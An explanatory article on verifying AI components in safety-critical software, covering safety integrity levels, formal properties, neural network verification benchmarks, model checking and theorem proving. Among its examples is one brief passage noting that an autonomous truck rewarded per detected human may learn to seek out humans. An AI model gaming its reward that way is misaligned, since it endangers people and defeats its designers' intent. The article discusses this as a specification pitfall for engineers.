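# Choosing how to verify AI in safety software: the AI method, the property to be proven and explainability

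## What verification has to show when safety software contains AI

Safety software is software whose failure can let people come to harm. It runs railway signals, medical devices, the emergency shutdown systems of chemical plants and the interlocks that stop a machine when somebody opens its guard. Engineers have spent decades developing methods to check such software before anyone relies on it, and most of these methods are designed for software that people wrote step by step from a list of requirements. Artificial intelligence (AI) departs from that process to very different degrees, since an AI component may be a page of rules that an expert dictated or a few million numbers that no person chose.

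### Safety functions and their failure targets

Engineers call this discipline functional safety. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, and the machinery, process and nuclear industries have their own standards based on it. An IEC overview of the standard (IEC, 2022) describes functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. A light curtain that stops a robot when someone steps through contributes to functional safety because it has to sense something and react, whereas a fence around the robot contributes only to overall safety.

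The basic unit is the safety function. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) quotes the standard's definition, which is in essence a function that brings a plant, vehicle or machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, in the face of a given hazard. In IEC's own example, a valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, so that the vessel does not rupture. This requirement specifies what the function must do, and a second specifies how reliably it must do it. In the example, the function must cut the risk by a factor of 150, so it may fail in at most one in 150 of the cases where it is needed.

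IEC 61508 sorts these reliability requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that acts seldom, such as an emergency shutdown, the measure is the average probability of a dangerous failure each time the hazard calls on it, which engineers call a demand. For a function that acts often or all the time, it is the average number of dangerous failures per hour. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the British Institution of Engineering and Technology, gives the full range as 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ per hour. Each level covers one factor of ten:

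| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The last figure in the table, 10⁻⁹ per hour, means one dangerous failure in about 114,000 years of operation. The standard does not allow a stricter target for a single system. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of the standard's third edition, keeps 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour as lower limits, on the grounds that relatively complex systems cannot currently do better.

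A SIL applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the valve, so the phrase "a SIL 2 neural network" is imprecise. The network is only one part of that function, and the other parts account for some of the permitted failures.

### Properties, counterexamples and proofs

Verification means showing with objective evidence that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation means showing that it suits its intended use. IET phrases these as the questions "have we built it right?" and "have we built the right thing?"

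A hypothetical shutdown function for a chemical reactor reads the temperature t and the pressure p, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and outputs either "shut down" or "keep running". It must output "shut down" whenever t is at least 0.8. The requirement does not specify the output when t is below 0.8. AI might be useful there because some combinations of moderate temperature and high pressure may also be dangerous, and the operators may have years of records of them but no formula for identifying them.

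A property is a precise statement about behaviour. The requirement becomes a property when it is written as "for every t from 0.8 to 1 and every p from 0 to 1, the output is 'shut down'". The set of properties that a component must have is its specification. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, point out that most verification needs a specification, whatever the technique, and that many specifications have the form "if the input meets one condition, the output meets another". A counterexample is a concrete case that breaks a property. If the function does not output "shut down" at t = 0.83 and p = 0.10, that one case refutes the property, however many other inputs give the right output.

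Formal verification mathematically proves or refutes a property for all the cases it covers. A program that does this, called a verifier, takes the function and the property and either reports that the property holds, produces a counterexample, or stops without an answer. A verifier is sound if it reports "holds" only when the property holds, and complete if it always reports "holds" when the property holds.

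A verifier can easily be sound or complete without being both. For example, a verifier that always gives up is sound but useless. If it always reported "holds" instead, it would be complete but dangerous. Ordinary testing is also complete but unsound if "every test passed" is treated as a report that the property holds, because a correct function passes every test, but so do many wrong ones. Soundness matters more for safety software because an unsound verifier may let a bad function into the plant, whereas an incomplete one may fail to confirm a good shutdown function, which takes up engineers' time and may require a redesign.

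Even a sound proof covers only the property as written. If the reactor's seals fail at t = 0.75, a function proven to shut the reactor down from t = 0.8 upwards passes verification but fails validation. Specification errors like this are a common cause of control system failures. IEC's overview cites a study by the UK's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was the specification in 44% of cases, and design and implementation in only 15%. The sample is small and predates AI in such systems, but AI does not make the right threshold easier to find.

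### Why nobody accepts safety software on tests alone

Nobody can predict when a particular relay will wear out, but engineers can measure the failure rate over thousands of relays. IEC calls this a random hardware failure. Software failures are systematic. The error is in the program from the first day, and the same input in the same circumstances triggers it every time, so any randomness comes from the inputs.

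Suppose the shutdown function is right everywhere except in one tiny square, with t between 0.831 and 0.839 and p between 0.101 and 0.109, where it leaves the reactor running. A tester who tries every combination of t and p in steps of 0.01 runs 2,121 tests in the region where t is at least 0.8. All of them pass, because the square lies between the grid points. If dangerous conditions were spread evenly over that region, the function would fail about once in 3,100 demands, which is in the SIL 3 band. But if this reactor tends to overheat at low pressure, in just that square, the same function could fail nearly every time.

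A finer grid would catch this square but miss a smaller one, and the number of tests grows quickly with the number of sensors. With ten sensors instead of two, steps of 0.01 make about 10²⁰ combinations, which would take about 3.5 million years to test at a million tests a second. Testers can estimate a failure rate by sampling at random, but they need more failure-free tests for a lower target failure rate, and the samples must resemble the demands that will arise in the plant.

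So the conventional approach adds other evidence. IET describes strict requirements for analysis during the design, to show that each stage is free of error or misunderstanding when the design is compared with the requirements and the code with the design. Engineers also keep the architecture simple and install redundant channels that vote, preferably of different designs so that one mistake does not disable them all.

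None of this measures the failure rate of the software. According to the IEC draft, the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but developers may still claim the target for a safety function once they have met all the requirements of the standard. The SIL figure for software is therefore a convention based on practical experience in industry of which methods keep errors out. That experience comes overwhelmingly from programs that people wrote, so it is weak support for a component produced by training.

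### What training takes away

In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts a model until its behaviour fits a body of data, and no programmer decides the details. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes how this limits the usual evidence. Assessors cannot trace a requirement through the design to the code. In practice, the training data serve as the specification, and they may not match what the designers intended. Retraining the model to remove one error can change its output on every other input, so engineers have to repeat all the tests. For a complex model, the only evidence left is often testing from the outside, which conventional practice already regards as insufficient. Adelard doubts that, in many cases, any amount of such testing could give the confidence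 that engineers expect of conventional software.

Adelard also argues that a complete specification is usually impossible in principle, because anyone who could state the right output for every input could probably write the program without AI. That seems correct, but a partial specification can be enough to prove the most important property. The shutdown function has no complete specification either, since nobody knows the best decision for every mixture below 0.8. It still has one exact property above 0.8, and this is the one that prevents damage to the reactor.

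Some properties of trained models can also be proven. Farrell and colleagues list several families of mathematical techniques for doing this with neural networks, and a regular competition between the tools. Their disagreement with Adelard is smaller than it looks, because Adelard has in mind models that take in images or video. Those models have an enormous number of possible inputs, and a task such as "find the humans in this picture" gives no exact property to prove. A network with two inputs and a threshold is far easier to verify. What can be proven depends on the size of the model and on whether anyone can write the property down.

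Every trained component must stop learning before verification begins. IET regards a system that keeps learning in operation as inconsistent with conventional functional safety standards, because each change requires a new impact assessment and verification before the system returns to service. Adelard takes much the same view, because the alternative is to show that every possible future change is safe.

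### What each AI method gives a verifier to work on

Adelard divides AI into symbolic systems, which people curate, and non-symbolic systems, which algorithms derive from data. According to Farrell and colleagues, symbolic systems are often more transparent and easier to verify, but non-symbolic ones typically cope better with large problems. This division is too coarse for choosing a verification technique, because a verifier works on the finished product, and products differ a good deal within each group.

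**Written rules** are the oldest method. An expert writes rules such as "if t is at least 0.8, shut down", and a program applies them. DAISY, a hospital triage assistant among Farrell and colleagues' case studies, applies clinicians' rules to vital signs, reported symptoms and other patient information, and leaves the judgement to a clinician. A verifier can read the logic and easily check a single rule, but errors tend to come from combinations of rules, such as when a later rule cancels an earlier one.

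**A decision tree** applies a series of tests to the input, such as whether t is below 0.8 and then whether p is above 0.6, and each path through the tests ends in a decision. Adelard counts trees as symbolic, though algorithms also learn them from data. Either way, the tree divides the input space into a finite number of regions (here, rectangles in the square of t and p), each with one output, so a verifier can check them one by one.

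**A neural network** passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps. Training adjusts the weights, most often until the outputs match examples that people have labelled. The trained network is an arithmetic formula, usually a very large one. A toy network with a single unit might compute max(0, 5t + p − 4) and trigger a shutdown when the result is above zero. It breaks the shutdown property at exactly one point, t = 0.8 and p = 0, where the result is zero. A person can work this out on paper for one unit, but not for a million weights. A machine may still be able to, because the formula describes exactly what the network computes.

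**Reinforcement learning** trains a controller by trial and reward. It produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, which is often a neural network. Suppose the policy sets the flow of coolant to the reactor. Each action changes the next temperature, which in turn changes the next action, so a proof about a single output shows little about whether the controller is safe. The verifier also needs a model of the reactor and must analyze the policy and the reactor as one system. The reward cannot replace a specification. IET gives the example of an autonomous truck that is rewarded for each human it detects and may therefore learn to look for humans.

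**A language model** produces text by predicting how a given text is likely to continue, based on a vast body of writing. Adelard mentions summaries of plant data for operators as a possible nuclear use. Such summaries are open-ended text, and nobody knows how to turn the requirement "the summary leaves out nothing important" into a formula. If developers restrict the output to "shut down" or "keep running", a property can describe the output exactly, but an input such as an operator's log entry is still prose. When a language model writes a program that engineers then install, the program runs in the plant rather than the model, so a verifier can treat it like any other code.

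The shutdown property is worded the same for a rule, a tree and a network, but proving it takes only a glance in one case and heavy computation in another. For the coolant controller, the property has to describe how the temperature changes over time. For a log entry in plain words, "t is at least 0.8" may not describe the input at all. Properties also vary, and a rule for every input, safe behaviour over time and a low failure rate each need different evidence. Anyone who has to approve such a component therefore needs to know which technique can supply the evidence for that AI method and that property.

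## How the property decides what counts as evidence

To establish a property, one must rule out every possible counterexample. The method depends on whether a counterexample is one input, a pair of inputs or a sequence of events. A failure rate is different because no single counterexample can disprove it. A technique that examines inputs one at a time cannot find a fault that appears only in a comparison of two inputs.

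In the formulas below, f(t, p) is the output of the shutdown function at temperature t and pressure p, where 1 means "shut down" and 0 means "keep running".

### One input

The shutdown property is a rule over a whole region of inputs:

t ≥ 0.8 implies f(t, p) = 1, for all t and p

A single input with output 0 refutes a rule that forbids that output throughout a region of inputs. Engineers can write such rules when the inputs are measured quantities. The oldest benchmark for neural network verifiers, ACAS Xu, consists of networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision, based on five numbers about the other aircraft's position and movement. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) cites one of the ACAS Xu designers' rules, which says that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly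 ahead and approaching.

Local robustness means that small changes to one given input do not change the decision. For a given point (t₀, p₀) and a small distance ε, the formula is:

|t − t₀| ≤ ε and |p − p₀| ≤ ε imply f(t, p) = f(t₀, p₀), for all t and p

For the point (0.5, 0.3) and ε = 0.02, the decision must be the same throughout a square 0.04 wide centred on that point. One point in the square with a different decision disproves the property. A proof covers only this square, so a claim about a thousand recorded situations needs a thousand proofs.

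One input can also refute a claim about two functions. After retraining, engineers may want to show that the new version makes the same decisions as the old one throughout some region of inputs. Any input in that region on which the two versions disagree is a counterexample.

### Two inputs

Operators would probably expect the shutdown function to be monotonic in temperature, so that extra heat never turns a shutdown into permission to run:

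t' ≥ t implies f(t', p) ≥ f(t, p), for all t, t' and p

Suppose that f(0.70, 0.5) = 1 and f(0.75, 0.5) = 0. Neither output is wrong by itself, because the specification leaves the decision open below 0.8. Together, they show that the function stops the reactor at one temperature but lets it run at a higher one. Testers who compare single outputs with a list of right answers will never notice this inconsistency.

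Monotonicity can also save much of the work. If the function is monotonic in both temperature and pressure, a single test at t = 0.8 and p = 0 is enough to decide whether the shutdown property holds, because every other point in the region has at least that temperature and pressure. The toy network max(0, 5t + p − 4) is monotonic in both and fails only at this point.

Global robustness extends local robustness from one given input to all inputs. It makes sense only for numerical outputs, because a function with two possible decisions has to switch somewhere, and two inputs on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close. So suppose that the shutdown function first computes a risk score g(t, p). Following the definition that Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use, the score is globally robust if:

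|t' − t| ≤ ε and |p' − p| ≤ ε imply |g(t', p') − g(t, p)| ≤ δ, for all t, t', p and p'

Their example is a cruise control that should not react very differently to two similar traffic situations.

Individual fairness has almost the same form. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, describes it as the requirement that similar individuals get similar outputs. If one shutdown function served two identical reactors and took the reactor's number as a third input, individual fairness would require f(t, p, 1) = f(t, p, 2) for all t and p. Group fairness needs different evidence because it compares how often whole groups receive a decision, so no pair of people can refute it.

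### Events over time

The coolant controller needs properties of runs, which are sequences of states. If tₖ is the temperature at step k, one requirement is:

tₖ < 0.8, for every run and every k

A run with the temperatures 0.70, 0.76 and 0.81 refutes this property after three readings. Computer scientists call "nothing bad ever happens" a safety property and "something good eventually happens" a liveness property. Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction informally, and *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) recounts how Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made it exact. A finite beginning of a run can refute a safety property, but it can't refute a liveness property, because the run could still continue in a way that satisfies it. "Safety" is a technical term here, so "the log file never exceeds one gigabyte" is a safety property even though nobody comes to harm if it fails.

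Suppose that the reactor must eventually cool below 0.2 after a shutdown:

tₖ < 0.2 for some k, in every run after a shutdown

A log that shows 0.3 for ten hours does not refute the claim that the temperature will eventually fall below 0.2, since it may still do so in the eleventh. Only a run that stays at 0.2 or above forever would refute it. Engineers can sometimes describe such a run on paper as a cycle that repeats forever, but nobody can observe one. A runtime monitor, a separate component that watches the AI during operation, can therefore detect a breach of a safety property but not of a liveness property.

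In practice, "eventually" is usually too weak a requirement. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) points out that people want a result within, say, two seconds, and that a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. The requirement for IEC's pressure valve is of this kind. Liveness proofs are still useful because they often include a count of the steps to the goal, which gives a time bound.

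Many requirements mix both kinds. "Keep the pump on until the temperature is below 0.2" combines "never switch the pump off at 0.2 or above" with "the temperature eventually falls below 0.2". Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs splits this way, so engineers can prove the two parts with different techniques.

Software that does nothing satisfies every safety property. Similarly, if the shutdown function always outputs "shut down", it obeys the shutdown rule, is robust around every input, and is monotonic and fair, but the plant never runs. The specification therefore also needs a rule for when the reactor must keep running, such as f(t, p) = 0 whenever t and p are both below 0.3.

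### Rates and probabilities

A failure rate is a claim about a probability. If D is the distribution of the demands that arise in the plant, a limit of one dangerous failure in 1,000 demands is:

P(f(t, p) = 0) ≤ 10⁻³, for demands (t, p) drawn from D

One failure does not refute the claim that a function fails, on average, no more than once in 1,000 demands. Even a function ten times better than that limit, failing once in 10,000 demands on average, has an almost 10% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 demands. Ten failures in 1,000 demands would be very strong evidence against the claim but would not strictly contradict it.

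*Probably Safe or Live* (2014) treats a bound on a probability as a property of the whole tree of possible runs, with a probability on each branch. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) gives the example of long-run average response time, which does not change when a finite stretch is added at the beginning of a run. The long-run average number of failures per hour behaves in the same way, so ten years of records do not logically determine it. The records are evidence only if we assume that future demands will resemble past ones.

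The distribution D matters as much as the function, as the example of the tiny faulty square showed. But a proof of the shutdown rule makes D irrelevant, because it shows that the function follows the rule on every demand. Where engineers can write an exact rule, proving that the function follows it is therefore worth more than estimating how often the function breaks it.

Calibration is also a claim about many cases. If the function reports a probability of danger, then of all the situations to which it gives 90%, about 90% should turn out to be dangerous:

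P(danger, given that the reported probability is q) = q, for all q

A harmless situation with a reported 90% is no counterexample, since about one in ten should be harmless.

| Property | Form of counterexample | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule over an input region | One input in the region | Proof for every input in the region |
| Local robustness | One input close to the given one | Proof for the neighbourhood of that input |
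| Monotonicity, global robustness, individual fairness | A pair of inputs | Proof for every relevant pair |
| Nothing bad ever happens | A finite sequence of events | Proof for every state that the system can reach, with a model of the plant |
| Something good eventually happens | An unending run | Proof of progress towards the goal, such as a limit on the number of steps |
| Failure rate, group fairness | No single case | A large sample of representative cases, or a calculation from a known distribution |
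| Calibration | No single case | Comparison of reported probabilities with outcomes in many cases |

### Why nobody can specify a pedestrian

The formulas for the reactor use quantities that the function receives as inputs. A pedestrian detector in a car receives pixels. Its most important property has the same form as the shutdown rule:

if x shows a pedestrian, then f(x) = "pedestrian", for all images x

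A single missed pedestrian disproves the claim that the system detects a pedestrian whenever an image shows one. Proving the claim requires a definition of "shows a pedestrian" in terms of the brightness of each pixel, and nobody can write one that covers a child behind a parked van, a cyclist pushing a bicycle and a man in a dark coat at night. Such a definition would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector. Adelard's argument against complete specifications, which *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) also makes, therefore applies even to a single property.

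Specifying which images matter is just as hard. Most combinations of pixel values are noise that no camera will ever record, so there is no reason to require a particular output for them. Cordeiro and colleagues call the inputs that a network will encounter the "data manifold" and note that in most cases it has no precise mathematical definition. Researchers usually approximate it by small regions around each training image.

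People can still tell whether a photograph shows a pedestrian. This makes it possible to test one image at a time, but it does not give a prover a formal statement to prove.

### What engineers verify instead

Engineers can check **local robustness** without defining what a pedestrian is. They take a photograph and check whether any small change to its pixels alters the detector's decision. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) write in *The CAISAR Platform* that the property is popular because it remains well defined for images and text, where a full specification is often impractical or impossible.

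A proof of local robustness applies only to a given photograph and a set range of changes to it, which can be minute. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for indoor robots in which the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The best tools solved 99 of its 100 problems, but a robot driving across a room moves its camera much further than the benchmark covers.

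Verification of text classifiers relies on a similar substitute. For another benchmark in the competition, researchers took sentences, such as users' questions about whether they are talking to a robot, generated variations with the same meaning, and converted each one into 30 numbers. The verifier must prove that a classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains all the variations of a sentence. A user may still choose a wording that falls outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

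**System-level properties** describe the whole machine in terms of distances and speeds. For example, "The car never comes within one metre of a person while it is moving" is a safety property that engineers can write exactly. In a case study by Farrell and colleagues, a monitor checks the distance between a robot and a human operator during operation in a simulated warehouse, with limits based on standards for robots that work alongside people. Dolcetti and colleagues criticize the field for verifying models rather than systems, and using system-level properties is a natural way to address that criticism.

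However, they do not remove the perception problem. To prove that the car keeps its distance, engineers have to assume something about the detector, such as that it reports every person within 30 metres. This is the property that nobody could specify. A monitor in a real warehouse also depends on detecting the human first.

**Statistical claims** replace the definition with human judgement. People label a large sample of images, and testers use the labels to estimate how often the detector misses a pedestrian. They may conclude that it misses at most one in 10,000, but they can't tell from this figure which ones. If the detector nearly always misses people in wheelchairs and the sample contains few of them, the estimated miss rate will still be low.

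### The criticism of local robustness

Several researchers argue that the field has concentrated too much on local robustness. Alberti and colleagues write that it remains centred on robustness properties, and Fukuda and colleagues call verification that compares several inputs "much underexplored". The 2026 competition supports their view, since 11 of the 24 benchmark sets in its main track, containing about two-thirds of the individual problems, were about proving some form of local robustness. The competition also had a set of 50 monotonicity problems for ACAS Xu networks, but this set was outside the main track because fewer than half of the teams voted for it.

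The main objection is that local robustness does not show that the original decision was right. If the shutdown function outputs "keep running" at t = 0.9 and p = 0.1, and at every point nearby, it is locally robust there, but the reactor still overheats. A detector that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow in a photograph and in every slightly altered version of it is also locally robust.

A correct function can also fail the test. If the right decision changes at t = 0.8, a correct function is not robust at t = 0.79 with ε = 0.02, because a small rise in temperature should change the decision. So local robustness is neither sufficient nor necessary for correctness.

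Researchers can partly repair this by starting only from images that people have labelled and that the network classifies correctly. They then report "certified accuracy", the share of test images for which the decision is both correct and provably robust. Ladner and colleagues tested six image classifiers whose training was designed to make robustness provable. The networks classified 41% to 85% of the test images correctly, but their certified accuracy was only 28% to 66%. Certified accuracy is less misleading than robustness alone, and a counterexample close to a correctly classified photograph is usually a real error. But the images that a car records on the road have no labels, so nobody knows whether a provably robust decision about them is correct.

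### Whether richer specifications solve the problem

One reply is that the language researchers used to specify properties held the tools back. The first version of VNN-LIB, the standard language, allowed only one network with one input and one output, so researchers could not directly write a property that compares two inputs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that removes this limit.

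To check whether the risk score g is monotonic in temperature, an engineer declares the network twice and states that both declarations refer to the same model. The first copy receives (t, p) and the second (t', p'). The engineer then describes a counterexample as t' ≥ t, p' = p and g(t', p') < g(t, p). If the solver finds such values, they refute the property, and if it proves that none exist, the network is monotonic in temperature. Before engineers could declare a network twice, researchers merged the copies into one larger network. This meant that they verified a different file from the one that would run, and the solver could not reuse results about one copy for the other.

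The competition shows that verifiers can already handle much more than local robustness. "Solved" in this table means that the best tool either proved the property or found a counterexample:

| Benchmark | Properties | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | Engineers' rules over input regions | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | Local robustness, local monotonicity, if-then rules | 62 of 62 |
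| Networks inside computer systems | Limits on prediction error, monotonicity | 194 of 194 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | Two conditions at every possible state | 12 of 12 |
| Difficult image classifiers | Local robustness | 38 of 60 |

This does not mean that monotonicity is easier to prove than local robustness. The image problems were deliberately hard, and 18 of the 60 were included because a leading verifier had failed to solve them in 1,000 seconds. The networks also differ in size. The controllers have two to six inputs and at most a few thousand parameters.

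A tool may also be unable to decide a property even when the property can be written down. Alberti and colleagues wrote a specification that two networks with five inputs never differ by more than 0.125, and every prover they tried ran out of time. Fukuda and colleagues have since developed a method for global robustness. In a test on 817 problems, it solved more than earlier methods did, but it can still raise false alarms.

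The reply is therefore convincing for networks whose inputs are a few measured quantities, such as the shutdown function. It is much weaker for perception, because a richer language offers new ways to relate inputs and networks to each other but does not define a pedestrian.

One attempt in the competition to get around this uses two neural networks. The first draws a picture of the scene from the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that vary the surroundings. The second estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the original distance. The property now has five inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and one of them, the distance, has a clear physical meaning. The best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. But each proof covers only pictures that the first network can draw, and nobody has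 a formula for checking whether those include what a real camera will see.

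## Rule-based programs: model checking and theorem proving

Rule-based programs avoid the pedestrian problem because their conditions, such as "the reading is high", refer to named quantities, and engineers can write properties in the same terms. But even if each rule looks right, some order of events may lead the program into a state that nobody intended. Model checking searches for such sequences. Where there are too many possibilities to search, engineers can try theorem proving instead, which means proving the property by logical argument.

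### Model checking, step by step

Suppose that a program receives one temperature reading per second from the reactor. The reading is high or low, or it is missing because the sensor sent nothing. A single false reading should not stop the plant, so the requirement is that the program must shut the reactor down after two high readings with no low reading between them. The programmer uses three modes and four rules:

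1. In normal mode, if the reading is high, go to alarm.
2. In alarm mode, if the reading is high, go to shut down.
3. In alarm mode, if the reading is not high, go back to normal.
4. Otherwise, stay in the current mode.

A draft ISO/IEC specification on verifying AI systems (2025) defines the model that a model checker needs by its possible states, initial states and the transitions between states. Here the states are the three modes, the initial state is normal mode, and each mode has three transitions, one for each kind of reading.

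The engineer then writes the property in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time:

□(high → ○((high → shut down) W low))

The symbol □ means "at every step", ○ means "at the next step", and "p W q" means that p holds until q does, or forever if q never does. "Shut down" refers to the mode after the program has processed the reading. The formula means that after a high reading, and until a low reading arrives, any further high reading must put the program in shut-down mode.

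To check this, the tool has to remember something that the program does not store, namely whether a high reading has arrived since the last low one. It adds this yes-or-no fact to the state and explores every transition from the initial state:

| Mode, and high since last low? | High reading | Low reading | Missing reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, no | Alarm, yes | Normal, no | Normal, no |
| Alarm, yes | Shut down, yes | Normal, no | Normal, yes |
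| Normal, yes | **Alarm: violation** | Normal, no | Normal, yes |
| Shut down, yes | Shut down, yes | Shut down, no | Shut down, yes |
| Shut down, no | Shut down, yes | Shut down, no | Shut down, no |

The checker reports "high, missing, high" as the path to the violation. The first high reading raises the alarm, the missing one resets it, and the second high reading only raises it again. Alarm mode is in effect a counter, and rule 3 resets it when the sensor has provided no evidence that the temperature fell.

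Changing "not high" to "low" in rule 3 fixes the program, because a missing reading then leaves it in alarm mode. The checker now reaches only four combinations of mode and memory, and none of their twelve transitions breaks the property. Every transition leads back to one of those four, so the result covers runs of any length. For a finite model, this kind of search is sound and complete if the computer has enough time and memory.

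### The Care-O-bot study

*Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification* (Webster, Dixon and colleagues, 2016) applied model checking to a real robot butler, the Care-O-bot. The robot worked in an ordinary suburban house, which the University of Hertfordshire had fitted with more than 50 sensors. A set of 31 if-then rules determined its actions. For example, one rule lowered the robot's tray when the tray was raised and empty.

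The researchers translated the rules into a model for the model checker SPIN and verified four properties. When the person tells the robot to go to the kitchen, it eventually goes there, and the same holds for the sofa. If the person has been on the sofa for an hour with the television on, the robot eventually comes and asks about watching together. At 5 p.m., the robot eventually registers that the person's medicine is due.

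The rules themselves left nothing to chance, so all the uncertainty in the model came from the person. The first model gave the person six options each hour, such as watching television or sending the robot to the kitchen. The researchers then recorded someone who lived in the house for about four and a half days and used the log to build three more models. All four properties held in every model, but the cost of checking them varied a great deal. These are the figures for the medicine property:

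| Model of the person | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Six options | 302,160 | 9.7 s |
| 21 hours of the log, replayed exactly | 51,009 | 3.6 s |
| 26 separate activities | 1,122,836 | 104 s |
| 133 combinations of overlapping activities | 4,430,294 | 848 s |

From the first model to the last, the number of states grew by a factor of 15 and the time by a factor of 87. This growth, known as state explosion, is the main technical limit of model checking. Each new component multiplies the number of combined states, so twenty independent copies of the three-mode shutdown program would have about 3.5 billion.

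Some techniques reduce the number of states the checker must explore. ISO/IEC mentions partial order reduction, which avoids exploring different orders of independent events when they lead to the same result. Another technique starts with a coarse model that merges many states. If the checker finds a counterexample, the tool tests whether it can also occur in the original model and, if not, splits the merged states that caused the false alarm.

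Engineers can also simplify the model by hand. Dixon, Webster and colleagues did this for the same robot in *The fridge door is open*, leaving out delays of a minute or less and tracking an hour-long wait in 15-minute steps. Their model had 130,593 states, compared with at least 652,573 in the group's first attempt, and checking each property took 6 to 12 seconds. However, checking such a model can't reveal a fault that depends on the omitted delays.

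### What the model leaves out

The study by Dixon and colleagues also shows how much a result depends on the model of the environment. They could not prove any of the properties that the group had proved in its first attempt, including that the robot eventually goes to the kitchen when told to.

The robot had the same rules, but in the first model the doorbell never rang. Only the person could trigger a behaviour in that model, so two behaviours never competed. Dixon and colleagues let every sensor change at any moment and included the robot's priorities. Going to the kitchen had priority 40, and other behaviours could interrupt it. An open fridge door had priority 60 and a ringing doorbell 80, so the robot might never get to the kitchen. Of the seven properties they checked, three held and four failed, as they had expected.

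The later models by Webster and colleagues describe the person in much more detail, but they still assume that the sensors are perfectly accurate. Such an assumption can hide a fault. In the shutdown program, the original rules fail only when a reading is missing, so the checker would have approved them if the engineer had modelled only high and low readings.

The safest choice is to allow every possible input, but sensors that change freely also permit runs that seem unrealistic, such as one in which a doorbell rings all day. Engineers must then decide whether a counterexample is a real danger or an artefact of the model. This may be hard to tell, since a broken doorbell could produce the same signal.

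### Theorem proving

In theorem proving, an engineer shows by logical steps that the property follows from a description of the program, and software checks the steps or finds some of them. *Safe-ROS* (2025), which presents an architecture for robots in safety-critical settings, likewise distinguishes deductive proof, which shows that the system's description implies the property, from model checking, which tests the property against a model.

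Suppose that the shutdown program must work for any number n of high readings, with n set by each plant. It keeps a counter c and shuts the reactor down when c reaches n. A model checker can examine n = 2 or n = 50, but it needs a separate run for each value. A proof can cover all of them with an invariant, a statement that stays true at every step:

until the shutdown, c = the number of high readings since the last low one

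Both numbers start at 0. A high reading adds 1 to both, a low reading sets both to 0, and a missing reading changes neither. The invariant therefore always holds, and the program shuts down at the nth high reading for any n. With the faulty rule, the argument fails at the missing reading, which sets c to 0 but leaves the true number unchanged.

Continuous physics is the other main reason to prefer a proof, because a moving car passes through infinitely many positions and speeds. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, build on a proof about cruise control by Loos and colleagues, who used a theorem prover called KeYmaera. The core of the safety condition compares the points at which two cars would stop:

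x₁ + v₁²/(2b) + margin < x₂ + v₂²/(2B)

Here x₁ and v₁ are the position and speed of the car behind, and x₂ and v₂ are those of the car ahead. The car behind can brake at a rate of at least b, the car ahead might brake at the maximum rate B, and the margin allows for reaction time. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with b = 5 and B = 10 metres per second squared, the car behind needs 90 metres to stop and the car ahead needs 45. The gap must therefore exceed 45 metres plus the margin. Loos and colleagues started with two cars in one lane and extended the proof to any number of cars and lanes, which no search through individual cases could cover.

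The disadvantage of theorem proving is the labour it requires. Dennis and colleagues describe such proofs as generally time-consuming and dependent on highly skilled users. Tools can do part of the work. The verifier for the programming language Dafny, for example, translates a program and its specification into logical conditions and passes them to an automatic solver. But when a proof attempt fails, the engineer often gets no counterexample and has to work out whether the program is wrong or the proof is merely incomplete. For a program with only a few modes and inputs, model checking is usually the better first choice.

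### Probabilities for uncertain environments

Ordinary model checking treats a missing reading as possible, however rare it is. Probabilistic model checking assigns a probability to each transition and calculates how likely the program is to reach a given state.

Suppose the temperature stays high and each reading independently has a 10% chance of being missing. The repaired program shuts down within three readings if at least two arrive, which has a probability of 97.2%. The original program needs two high readings in a row, so its probability is 89.1%. The faulty rule raises the chance of a late shutdown from 2.8% to 10.9%.

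This kind of result can contribute to a claim about a failure rate, but its accuracy depends on the probabilities in the model. If readings go missing because of a broken cable, the losses are not independent, and the real risk may be far higher than 2.8%.

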